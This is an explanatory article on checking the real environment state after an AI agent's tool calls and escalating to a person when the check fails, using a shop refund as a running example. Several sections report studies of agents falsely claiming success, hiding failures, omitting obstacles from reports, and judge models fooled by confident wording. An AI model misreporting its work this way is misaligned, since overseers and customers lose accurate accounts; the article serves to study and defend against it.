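# Checking the Actual State After an AI Agent Acts, and Asking a Human When the Check Fails

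## Background: actions, their effects and postconditions

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and reading the results. A tool may edit a file, fill in a web form or send a request to a payment system, and the agent can be wrong about what the tool did. Post-action state checking is a way to catch such errors. After an action, the agent or the software around it reads the actual file, form or payment record, compares it with what should now be true, and asks a person for help if the two differ. Most of the technique's vocabulary comes from the theory of program correctness and from robot planning, and much of it dates from around 1970.

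### The agent, its tools and the state outside

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and supplies details such as the order number and the amount to refund. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs the tool calls, keeps records and can stop the agent. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) quotes Microsoft's definition of it as "the runtime scaffolding that turns a language model into an agent". In the cycle that *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes for coding agents, the model proposes an action, the environment carries it out, and the harness passes back the result.

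The environment state is everything stored or true outside the model. For a coding agent, Shan and colleagues include the file tree, the current working directory, the available packages and the names each module exports. For a customer service agent, the state is mostly rows in databases, some of which may belong to another company.

Suppose a customer ordered a $40 lamp and a $60 kettle, and the lamp arrived broken. A customer-service agent must refund only the lamp, so it calls the refund tool. The harness might receive a timeout error after thirty seconds, or the tool might return "OK". Neither result shows what the database holds. The timeout may have occurred before the request reached the payment system, or after the system issued the refund but before the confirmation arrived. The "OK" may mean that the refund exists or only that it is queued, and the refund may be for the kettle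 instead of the lamp.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, give this situation a compact form. They write a tool call as (a, r, S, S′), where a is the action, r is the response that the agent receives, S is the true state before the action and S′ is the true state after it. If r always reflects the change from S to S′, they call the tool atomic: the action visibly succeeds or visibly fails. Much agent software assumes that tools behave this way. Real services often don't, and Mansoor and colleagues list four ways in which the assumption breaks:

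- The network times out after the service has started or finished the work.
- The action succeeds, but a read straight afterwards still returns the old data.
- The service carries out only part of a compound action, possibly with a response that signals success.
- Another program changes the record between the agent's last look at it and the agent's action.

An agent that treats "no response" as "no effect" will call the refund tool again, and the customer may receive $80. Having the model reflect on its mistake helps little here. Mansoor and colleagues point out that reflection and retry suit failures of reasoning, such as choosing the wrong tool or argument. When a payment has gone through and only the reply was lost, the model has no faulty reasoning to revise, and retrying duplicates the payment.

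An "OK" can lead to the opposite error, a false success, in which the agent says the task is done but the actual state shows it is not. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes one run in which the agent gave its final answer while an explicit "pending" status was visible in the same step. The harness may not catch this error. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, the most widely used agent frameworks end a step when the agent declares it finished in its own output, and later steps proceed on that basis. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) proposes the stricter rule that completing an action does not confirm a change in the world, and that the system should treat the change as known only after separate confirmation, such as a callback from the service or a user's approval.

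### Preconditions, postconditions and the Hoare triple

Before anyone can check a state, somebody has to specify what it should be. A precondition is a statement that must be true before an action for the action to be permissible. For the refund, the customer must have paid for the lamp and must not already have had the money back. Agents violate preconditions fairly often. In 4,398 recorded runs of a coding agent, Shan and colleagues found that 9,595 of 120,801 tool calls relied on a false assumption about the environment, such as that a missing file existed. Their system tests such assumptions before the call runs. Such a test could stop a refund on a non-existent order, but it runs too early to show whether a permissible refund went through.

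A postcondition is a statement that must be true of the state once the agent has done the action or task correctly. In this example, the order must have exactly one refund for the lamp, of $40. A frame condition states what the action must leave unchanged. Here, the kettle must still be paid for and other customers' orders must be as they were. An invariant is a statement that must hold before and after every action, for instance that refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid. An invariant can't replace a postcondition. After the double refund, the customer has got back $80 of the $100 they paid, so the invariant still holds, although the shop has lost $40.

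The standard notation combines the precondition, the action and the postcondition:

{P} action {Q}

This is a Hoare triple, which means that if P is true before the action starts, Q will be true when the action completes. For the lamp, it means that if the customer has paid for the lamp and has had no refund for it, then once the refund action completes, the order has exactly one refund for the lamp, of $40, and nothing about the kettle has changed. The clause about the kettle is a frame condition, which people often write into Q.

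Hoare introduced the notation in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) in a slightly different form, P {Q} R, where Q is the program. He credited the treatment largely to Robert Floyd, who had applied it to flowcharts. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the approach further back, to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing on checking a large routine.

Hoare warned that the triple guarantees Q only if the program finishes, and he listed an operating system's time limit among the things that might stop it. In the case of the timed-out refund, the caller can't tell whether the action completed, so it can't conclude Q from the triple alone. Hoare also assumed that evaluating a condition has no side effects. Mansoor and colleagues similarly require that a check only read the state, so that the harness can repeat it safely.

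Hoare, however, wanted to prove programs correct, and he held that one could in principle work out everything a program will do from its text. This is mostly impossible for an agent, because a language model chooses the next tool call and the payment service runs code that the agent's developers may never see. The postcondition therefore has to be tested after each action. It can still have the form Hoare gave it, a relationship between values that doesn't specify the method. His worked example was a program that divides x by y, giving quotient q and remainder r. Its postcondition is that x = r + y × q and that r is smaller than y. Similarly, the refund's postcondition doesn't specify which button the agent pressed.

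Bertrand Meyer turned these ideas into a working practice, "design by contract", which he set out in 1992. The caller of a routine must establish the precondition, and the routine must then ensure the postcondition. Researchers have since applied contracts to agents. *Contract2Tool* (2026) distinguishes a tool's schema, which describes how to call it, from its contract, which describes when the tool is appropriate and how it changes the state. A schema for the refund tool would list an order number, an item and an amount, but it would not rule out a second refund for the same lamp.

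The meaning of "postcondition" varies between these systems. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) attaches a triple to every tool. The harness keeps a record of trusted facts, runs a tool only if its precondition holds in that record, and adds the tool's result to the record only if the postcondition holds. But the postcondition tests only the returned result's structure, types and consistency with the record, so a well-formed "OK" could pass even if the database holds no refund. In the notation of Mansoor and colleagues, it tests r, while post-action state checking needs to test S′.

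Conditions also differ in how strongly they are enforced. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) treats a rule that the program tests as stronger than one it only states to the model, and a rule that the model has no tool to break as stronger still. An instruction to the agent such as "never refund an item twice" is of the weakest kind.

### The frame problem

Frame conditions are harder to write than postconditions because an action leaves almost everything unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this as the frame problem in 1969. In one of their examples, a person looks up a number in the telephone book and then dials it. To prove that the call would lead to a conversation, they had to add a premise that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With n actions and m facts that can change, they might have needed m × n such statements. For an agent with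 20 tools and a database with 500 fields, that would be 10,000 statements.

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes STRIPS, a planning program that gave each action a precondition, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. The precondition for going through a door from room 1 to room 2 was that the robot was in room 1 and the door connected the two rooms. The action deleted the robot's old location and added the new one. Facts on neither list stayed the same.

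This saves a lot of writing, but it is a convention about the planner's model of the world, and a real action may change things that its lists omit. For example, a refund tool might also cancel the warranty on the kettle. This problem has been hard to solve in ordinary software too. In *Framing the frame problem (new paper)*, Meyer (2015) still called it one of the most vexing open problems of verification, and proposed inferring from a routine's postconditions what the routine should leave unchanged.

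### Checking a robot's actions

STRIPS planned for Shakey, a mobile robot that the Artificial Intelligence Center at SRI (the Stanford Research Institute) studied from 1966 through 1972, according to *Shakey the Robot*. A second program, PLANEX, supervised the execution of the plans and was a precursor of today's state checks. In *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, Fikes (1971) explains that this supervision was needed because an operation may not accomplish what its designers intended, sensor data may be inaccurate, and small mechanical errors may occur. He also notes the similarity to Floyd's assertions about programs, so robot planning and program verification were connected from the start.

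Before each step, PLANEX tested whether the goal was already true. If not, it searched the plan backwards from the goal for the latest point whose requirements were all met, and continued from there. If there was none, it called STRIPS for a new plan.

Fikes describes an imagined task in which the robot must push three boxes together. Its model of the rooms is wrong in several ways: box 1 already stands next to box 2, an unrecorded box blocks the route, and a door listed as open is closed. The robot bumps into the unrecorded box, photographs it, adds it to the model and tries again. When it reaches box 1's expected location and touches nothing, it takes another picture and corrects the location in the model. PLANEX now finds that boxes 1 and 2 are together and skips the step for pushing them together. Because the door is closed, the requirements are then not met at any point in the plan,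 so STRIPS plans a route through two other doors.

Starting from the goal also works well for the timed-out refund, because the agent looks for an existing refund before issuing another. But PLANEX tested its conditions against the stored model, which improved only when an action ran into trouble and the robot took a picture. Any state check can have the same weakness. After a failure, the program could repeat an action or make a new plan, but the design had no step for asking a person.

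### The basic loop

With a request for help added, the loop has five steps.

1. **Act.** The agent issues the tool call and the harness runs it. If the check includes frame conditions, the harness needs a record of the state from before this point.
2. **Read the state.** The agent or the harness looks up the refunds on the order, without relying on the refund tool's response.
3. **Compare.** *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) names two necessary inputs: evidence of what happened after the action, and an independently specified account of what should have happened. The result is a verdict: the condition holds, it fails, or the answer is unknown.
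4. **Decide.** The verdict determines what may happen next, such as another read, a retry or a repair.
5. **Continue or ask a person.** Handing the decision or the task to a person, with the agent paused or stopped, is an escalation.

Mansoor and colleagues include the verdict "unknown" because a correct refund may take a moment to appear. Current robot research uses much the same arrangement. In *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2 over Full Task Execution Cycles* (2026), a verifier compares images from before and after an action with the expected effects and returns success, failure or ambiguity. If a robot tries to turn off a faucet but the water keeps running, the shutoff stays unresolved and recovery begins.

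In the shop example, suppose the refund tool timed out. If the database shows one $40 refund for the lamp and no change to the kettle, the verdict is "holds", and the agent can tell the customer the refund went through, without retrying. If it shows no refund, the agent may need to wait and check the database again before retrying. If it shows $40 refunded against the kettle, the refund went to the wrong item, and a person may have to correct it because repeating the call would not.

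Either the agent or the harness can run this loop, but the choice affects how much the result should be trusted. Bhardwaj and colleagues require an independent check that the agent cannot write to. An agent that can edit the check, or supply the value it tests, is in effect still evaluating its own work.

### Three triggers for asking a person

Post-action state checking triggers a request to a human only when a check fails, such as when the database should contain a $40 refund for the lamp but doesn't. The agent's own assessment of whether the refund went through doesn't affect this. Agents also involve people for other reasons, and a system may combine several of them.

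An agent can also ask a human because the model is uncertain, as it should when a customer's message doesn't make clear which item is broken. But that uncertainty depends on what the model has noticed, so an agent that has just read "OK" may continue without asking.

The remaining trigger is a fixed rule about risky actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026) gives payments, deletions and external messages as examples of irreversible side effects, and a company might require approval for all of them. The rule usually applies before the action, whether or not anything has gone wrong. If every refund over $30 needed a manager's approval, the agent would have to ask before refunding the lamp. Even if the manager approved the refund, the refund tool could still time out.

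## How far the tool's response, the agent's report and a judge model can be trusted

A developer has to write the state check, and the harness has to make extra reads after an action. Other signals take less work to get. The tool has already sent a response, and the agent normally reports at the end whether it finished. A company can also use a judge model, a language model that reads the record of a run and decides whether the task succeeded. If these signals were reliable, the shop could ask a person for help whenever one of them indicated a problem, without looking up the refund.

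### Wrong responses that look right

An agent can respond properly to a bad tool response only if it notices the fault. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents do notice. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks with simulated file systems, travel bookings, trading accounts and similar services. In most trials, software between the agent and its tools introduced one fault. Three kinds of fault produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool or a rejected parameter name. In the fourth kind, the call succeeded but the software altered the returned value, for example by shifting a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list. In the shop example, the agent would look up the price of the lamp and see $52 instead of $40.

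A separate language model then read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Its judgments matched a human coder's in 86% of the 92 trials both coded. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and excluded 226 in which the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

When the tool returned an error, agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials, and the rates for the three kinds of error were within a percentage point of each other. When the tool returned a plausible wrong value, the rate was 58.8%. That figure may overstate how often agents detected the wrong value, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked normally. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error channel and not to the content of the response. An error message is easy to recognize, but an agent can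 recognize a wrong value such as $52 only by comparing it with something else, like a price earlier in the conversation.

Kraishan compared three models that reason at length before answering with ordinary models from the same families and found that both groups recovered from faults at about the same rate. The reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and only the Qwen pair showed both differences clearly.

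The altered values had little effect on the final environment state. After such a fault, 60.4% of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model and task, while two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. This is partly because Kraishan's software changed only the response and left the underlying record correct. An agent that repeats a wrong price misinforms the customer without changing the database, so a state check would pass. If the agent wrongly refunds $52, a check can catch the error, but only if its expected amount comes from a source other than the altered response.

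Telling an agent to be careful may do little to improve detection. Kraishan added a line to the prompt for one pair of Claude models, asking the agent to check briefly after every call whether the result was what it expected. Detection rose by 0.6 points for the ordinary model and 2.5 points for the reasoning model, and neither change was statistically significant. Detection of plausible wrong values fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

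Other evidence is more favorable to prompting. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on tasks with simulated tools, with and without a prompt that warned of failures. When a tool returned a wrong but well-formed result on its first call only, the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 6.75% to 43.25% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.75% to 27.75%. MiniMax-M2.7 did not improve. A warning can thus help some of the stronger models a great deal, and Kraishan's null result, from one small model family, doesn't show that prompting fails in general. But Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 68.75% of tasks with the same prompt when no tool failed, so the silent fault still reduced its successes by about a third.

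### Silent failures in real tools

Kraishan and the ToolMaze benchmark used artificial faults. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited 15 scientific tools in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to biological databases and similar resources, to see whether working tools also fail silently. It counted a failure as silent if the call appeared to succeed, the information was inadequate for the task, and neither the agent nor the user was told. A typical case would be an API that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as if they were all the records.

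They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases. They built the test cases around suspected failures found in documentation, bug reports and similar material, so the result doesn't show how often tools fail in general. The API caused 52 of the failures, and the wrapper, the code that connects an API to the agent, caused 25. In one case, the API for a database of metabolic models returned no organism for a model, although the database's website displayed one. In another, a wrapper for a database of genetic variants dropped the field that shows which submissions contribute to a variant's overall classification.

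A better agent may notice that a field is missing, but it can't read information that the wrapper has removed. Singh and colleagues also observed that their agent generally disclosed obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often failed to mention possible truncation. A state check can have the same gaps. If the harness looks up refunds through an API that returns only the first page of results, it will miss a duplicate refund on the second page.

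### How often agents report success falsely

Customers usually see only the agent's own report. The largest body of evidence on these reports comes from *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), which analyzes recorded runs from two benchmarks. The first, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Its 9,876 runs came from eight model families, and the benchmark had already scored each run by comparing the final environment state with the correct one. Agents failed in 1,730 runs. Advani counted a failed run as a false success if the agent's last message included a phrase such as "has been processed" and did not admit failure. A human reader agreed with this classification for 91.5% of a sample of 200.

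The second benchmark, AppWorld, has coding agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. The agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it stops, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" whenever they finished, so Advani used only the other two, which sometimes wrote "fail". Of their runs with an explicit status, 1,879 failed, and in 1,425 of these the agent had written "success".

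The last column of the table is calculated from Advani's counts. For tau2-bench, the calculation counts every successful run as ending with a claim of success, so the true shares could be higher.

| Setting | Runs | Failed runs | False successes among failed runs | False claims among all claims of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | at least 11% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | at least 12% |
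| tau2-bench, telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | at least 0.4% |
| AppWorld | 2,468 | 1,879 | 75.8% | 71% |

When an agent failed a task for the airline or the retailer, it hid the failure nearly half the time. A shop that reads "your refund has been processed" wants to know how often such messages are false, and in those two domains at least one in nine were. The AppWorld figure is far worse, but it comes from models of the GPT-4o generation, which failed most of the tasks.

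The share of failures that were false successes varied widely between models. On tau2-bench, it was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. Advani read the Qwen model's reasoning and found that it typically went from reasons the action should have worked to a claim that it had, without a check of the state. On AppWorld, false successes made up 67% to 89% of failures, depending on the model.

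The telecom figure may be low because independent checking suppresses false success. In telecom, the simulated customer can also act on the environment and see what happened, so a customer whose phone still has no signal can contradict the agent. In the airline and retail domains, only the agent can change the environment state. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis. The result doesn't prove it, because tau2-bench has only one such domain, the telecom tasks also differ from the rest in other ways, and the 3% rests on 15 runs.

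Agents that control a body in a simulated house make similar errors. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 1,000 household tasks, such as turning on a lamp. The agent saw only images from its own viewpoint and had to end each task with a report, which the software compared with the actual state of the house. Claude Sonnet 4 made a false report in 69.9% of episodes, GPT-5.4 in 54.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.6%. For the ten models they studied most closely, between 65% and 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress toward the goal. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether such an agent misjudged the situation or just used the report to stop.

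Some agents had the opposite problem and kept going after they had finished the task. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of these it continued, mostly walking around, until it ran out of steps. A harness that relied on this agent's report would treat a finished task as unfinished and might start it again, which for a refund would mean paying twice.

Chen and colleagues withheld any signal of whether an action had worked, so their error rates don't apply directly to agents that receive tool responses. They also tested a small amount of feedback, telling the agent when an object was too far away or its path was blocked. With that feedback, Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but its rate of fully successful episodes rose by only 0.9 points. Many of the episodes that would have ended in a false report still failed, and more of them ended with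 no report.

### Reports after a visible failure

An agent can also give a false report after clearly seeing an error. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models 100 written scenarios in which a tool had already failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a test program had crashed. The models only had to write the reply to the user. With an ordinary prompt, they claimed success without evidence in 22.8% of replies.

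Pressure in the user's request seemed to greatly affect the rate of false success. In the three models tested first, the rate was close to zero when the request was neutral or merely urgent, and 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

An instruction to be open about failures reduced the overall rate to 9.3%. A required format with four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) reduced it to 0.8%, and human raters found more of the replies useful. A developer could easily adopt the format alongside state checks. However, every scenario contained a failure, so the experiment could not show whether the format also makes agents doubt actions that worked. The format also gives an agent no new information about the environment, so the agent could still fill in the evidence field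 with a misleading "OK" from the refund tool.

Newer models still have this problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. On most other alignment tests, the new and old models scored about the same. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Such an omission is harder to spot than a false claim because everything in the report may be true.

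### Judge models

If the agent's report is unreliable, a second model could read the whole run and judge whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on about 95 false successes and 105 true successes from tau2-bench. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence level, which Advani converted into a score for how suspicious the run looked.

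The measure of quality was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge exceeded 0.65 with any of the prompts, which included a checklist, an instruction to go through the run turn by turn, and a version with all of the agent's own messages removed.

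The best result, 0.640, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge when Advani removed the agent's closing message; with the message included, it scored 0.576. This fits Advani's explanation that judges take confident language as evidence of completion. Three judges scored failed runs 0.27 to 0.36 closer to "completed", on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent used phrases such as "successfully" than when it admitted failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored only 0.632 when it also received the task's full specification, including the expected actions.

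All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better. But a transcript contains tool responses and not the environment state, so a false "OK" may still look the same as a true one. A judge with permission to query the refund table could tell the difference, but it would then be doing a state check.

Models also make mistakes when they judge from images. In one group of the household tasks, the agent only had to look at an object and report its state, such as whether it was on or off. Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 90.4% of these episodes, GPT-5.4 in 72.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45.6%. Some of the failures may have happened because the agent didn't find a good view of the object, but a model that reads a screen after an action could also misread what it shows.

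### Text classifiers and the "4 to 8 times" claim

Much simpler software detected false success better than the judges did. Advani trained classifiers that count words and two-word phrases in the record of a run, give more weight to rarer ones, and learn which ones tend to accompany false success. On tau2-bench tasks absent from the training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. The word-counting classifiers take about a millisecond per run on an ordinary processor, while a call to a judge model takes about four seconds.

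Advani also reports that, for the same amount of human review, the classifier finds 4 to 8 times as many false successes as the best judge. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the judge caught 13%. This comparison is not fair, because the two methods worked on different mixtures of runs.

The share of false successes in each test set can be worked out from the published figures, given that the classifier and the judge each flagged 10% of runs. Half of the classifier's flags were correct, so the false successes it caught made up 5% of runs. These were 72% of all false successes, which therefore made up about 7% of runs (0.05 / 0.72). For the judge, 58% of flags were correct and these covered 13% of the false successes, so false successes made up about 45% of runs (0.058 / 0.13). This roughly matches the 95 false successes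 among the 200 runs in its test set. With that many, even a perfect judge limited to flagging 10% of runs could catch only about 21% of them. The judge's 13% should be compared with this 21%, while the classifier could in principle have caught every false success in its test set.

The classifier probably also had the advantage of being tested on tasks that appeared in its training data. Its recall figures correspond to an AUROC of around 0.9, which is closer to the 0.94 it achieved when training and testing shared tasks than to its score on new tasks.

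The classifier still leads after a correction for the mixture. If only 7% of runs were false successes and the judge kept the same hit and false alarm rates, it would catch very roughly 16% of them while flagging 10% of runs. AUROC is the safer basis for comparison because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are. The classifier's AUROC is 0.83, and the judge's is 0.64.

The AppWorld scores, 0.95 for the classifier and 0.54 for the best judge, don't show how well either method would find false successes among genuine ones. All the runs in this test had failed, and the task was to separate those in which the agent wrote "success" from those in which it wrote "fail". A judge that correctly decided that every run had failed would have no reason to rank one group above the other. A company wouldn't need a classifier for this task either, because it could read the agent's status directly.

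A classifier also has to learn the language of its domain. When Advani trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83. In tau2-bench, those labels depended on comparing the final environment state with the correct one. A shop would therefore need to check states, automatically or by hand, before it could train a classifier to reduce its need for such checks.

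Advani recommends using the classifier to choose runs for human review, and checking the environment directly when the stakes are higher. This seems right. A shop could run a classifier on every conversation to decide which ones to review first, but half of its flags are wrong when it flags 10% of runs, so the shop can't rely on it alone to tell whether a customer has been paid.

### The model's own doubt

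Asking for help when the model is unsure has two advantages over a state check. The agent can ask before it does any harm, and nobody has to specify in advance what the result should look like. A state check runs after the action, so it may detect a refund for the wrong item only once the money has gone.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, describe when an agent ought to ask. Let p be the probability that its decision is right, c_w the cost of a wrong action and c_l the cost of a person's time. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w, and asking always costs c_l. Asking is therefore cheaper whenever

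p < 1 − c_l / c_w

If a manager's review costs $10 and a wrong refund costs $40, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. This rule only works if the agent estimates that probability well. An agent that overestimates it by 10 percentage points will act without asking whenever the true probability is at least 65%.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest canceled a hotel booking. Each model received a case and was told how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. It made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand the case to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the stated accuracy to estimate the level at which each model would hand over half of its cases.

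This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, although both are from the same family. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, so these models tended to hand over most cases even when the rule was very accurate. Neither size nor architecture predicted the threshold. If a shop replaced one model with another and left the instructions unchanged, the number of requests to its managers could rise or fall sharply.

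The models also misjudged their own accuracy. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju left out the accuracy statement, they inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its choices. These estimates averaged 76% to 97% depending on the model, while actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average only because its errors canceled out. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on judging whether comments were toxic.

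Developers can improve this behavior. In one test, the correct policy was to ask when confidence was below 75%. GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and asking in 64.7% of cases at first, and in 87.1% when it was told that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking and was allowed to reason more. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, either change alone made almost no difference, but both together raised the figure from 62.0% to 78.8%.

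Training helped more. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on examples that worked through the cost calculation, and it then chose correctly in nearly 100% of cases, including on movie recommendations, which were not in its training data. But the model had learned to apply the calculation to an accuracy figure it was given. Without that figure, it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and its overall score fell to about 84%. When a wrong answer cost four times as much as asking, its score fell to between 48% and 68%.

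These were yes-or-no predictions made without tools, so the thresholds may be different for an agent that issues refunds. They also measure doubt about whether a decision is right, not whether an action took effect, so even a well-calibrated agent could accept a false "OK" from the refund tool.

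## How a check is specified

A written check compares values the harness reads from the environment with their expected values. For the broken lamp, four lines are enough, and each catches an error the others miss.

### The refund check, line by line

Suppose the shop keeps a table with one row per refund, and the customer's order is number 1182. The shortest useful check tests only that the table has a row for order 1182.

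**Line 1: the refunds table has a row for order 1182.**

This line catches a request that never arrived and a false "OK". It lets through a refund for the wrong item or amount. Mansoor and colleagues warn about the same gap in an invoice task, where an interrupted action can leave a row that lacks some of its required values. Their postcondition for that task has three parts:

row exists ∧ row.invoice_id = a.invoice_id ∧ row.amount = a.amount

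Here ∧ means "and", and a is the agent's tool call. The refund check needs similar conditions on its fields.

**Line 2: that row has the item "lamp", the price of the lamp on the order ($40) and the status "issued".**

A refund against the kettle now fails the check. So does a wrong refund of $52, because the shop takes the expected amount from the order. The invoice formula takes the expected amount from the agent's call, so it tests only whether the tool did what the agent asked. But the two lines together still let the double refund pass, because the first row remains correct when there is a second.

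**Line 3: the table has exactly one row for the lamp on order 1182.**

The count has to include every refund for the lamp, whatever its amount. If it included only rows for $40, it would miss a second refund of $52. Counts are easy to leave out. In another task from Mansoor and colleagues, the agent has to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, but their postcondition covers only the account's status and activation date. That postcondition would still hold if the agent sent two messages, so the check also needs to count the messages.

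Lines 1 to 3 cover only refunds for the lamp. They would still pass if the agent also refunded the kettle or an item on another customer's order, or if the refund tool canceled the kettle's warranty.

**Line 4: nothing else changed, apart from the other changes that a correct refund makes.**

This is the frame condition, and checking it requires a snapshot from before the action. The exception is needed because a correct refund usually changes more than one row. For example, the order's status might change to "partly refunded".

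In *AgentEval*, Gao (2026) starts with nearly the same questions about a refund agent: whether money moved exactly once and whether the agent changed only the authorized order. The full check also tests whether the refund has settled.

Data from failed runs suggest that all four lines of the refund check are worth writing. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 simulated business tasks such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. The paper analyzes 79,853 failed runs by 12 models and records how the final database differed from the correct one. The last column of the table gives the line of the refund check closest to each kind of difference.

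| Difference from the correct database | Share of failed runs | Closest line |
|---|---|---|
| Expected record or effect missing | 25.4% | 1 |
| Wrong value in a field | 77.6% | 2 |
| Wrong number of records | 57.0% | 3 |
| Extra, unintended change | 43.3% | 4 |

The categories overlap because one run can go wrong in several ways. Only about a quarter of the failed runs were missing something they should have produced, so a check that only confirmed the output existed would probably have passed many of the others.

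It helps to record a verdict for each line, not just for the whole check, because whoever handles the escalation needs to know what went wrong. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) does this for the simulated tools that benchmarks provide. It gives each tool a contract file with separate clauses for preconditions, effects and frame conditions, and tests the clauses on snapshots from before and after a call. It uses the term "phantom effect" when a tool reports success but none of its promised effects occurred, and "partial effect" when only some did. In the shop, a failure of line 1 means that the order has no refund, while a failure of line 3 when lines 1 and 2 hold means that the customer has had more than one refund for the lamp.

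### Checks over a state diff

Line 4 is short in English but awkward to program, because "nothing else" may cover thousands of rows. A state diff makes it manageable. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) presents a benchmark of 224 tasks on copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The benchmark's software takes a snapshot of every table before and after the run and lists the rows the agent added, deleted or updated. A row counts as updated if its primary key, the column that identifies it, appears in both snapshots but its other contents differ.

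The author of a task describes the correct changes in assertions. Each has four parts, which for the refund would be:

| Part | Value for the refund |
|---|---|
| Type of change | added |
| Table | refunds |
| Conditions on fields | order = 1182, item = lamp, amount = 40 |
| Expected count | 1 |

This one assertion covers most of what lines 1 to 3 require. Line 4 follows from what Pysklo and colleagues call the closed-world invariant, which requires every change in the diff to match an assertion or involve only fields on an ignore list, such as the time of the last update. If the agent also issued a second refund of $52 for the lamp, that row would not meet the assertion's conditions, so the count would still be one. But the check would fail because no assertion would match the row. In the benchmark, a task with any such unmatched change scores zero, even if the agent did everything else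 correctly.

With this rule, nobody has to foresee each kind of damage. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes what can happen without it. An agent reads an email, leaks a password and then sends a permitted reply. A rule that covers only reading and replying is still satisfied, because its author never thought of passwords. The paper suggests a restrictive default, under which any action the rules don't list is a violation. Agent-Diff applies such a default to changes in the state, so it would catch the leak only if the leak changed one of the tables in the snapshot.

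The drawback is that whoever writes the check must list every legitimate change. If the refund tool also updates the order's status, adds an accounting entry and queues an email, the check needs three more assertions. If any of them is missing, every correct refund causes a false alarm.

A live database is also harder to check. Pysklo and colleagues give each run its own copy of the data, so anything in the diff must come from that run. In a working shop, the diff would also include orders that other customers placed between the two snapshots. The harness could limit the diff to one customer's records, but it would then miss a refund the agent issued on somebody else's order.

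### Matching a stored correct state

For each task, Thinkingbox stores the database as it should look at the end, which Li and colleagues call the golden state, so it needs no assertions about individual changes. After a run, the software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, for both the actual and golden databases. If the hashes differ, it lists the fields that don't match. In 30 of the 507 tasks, a judge model also checks the agent's final message, for instance for confidential information.

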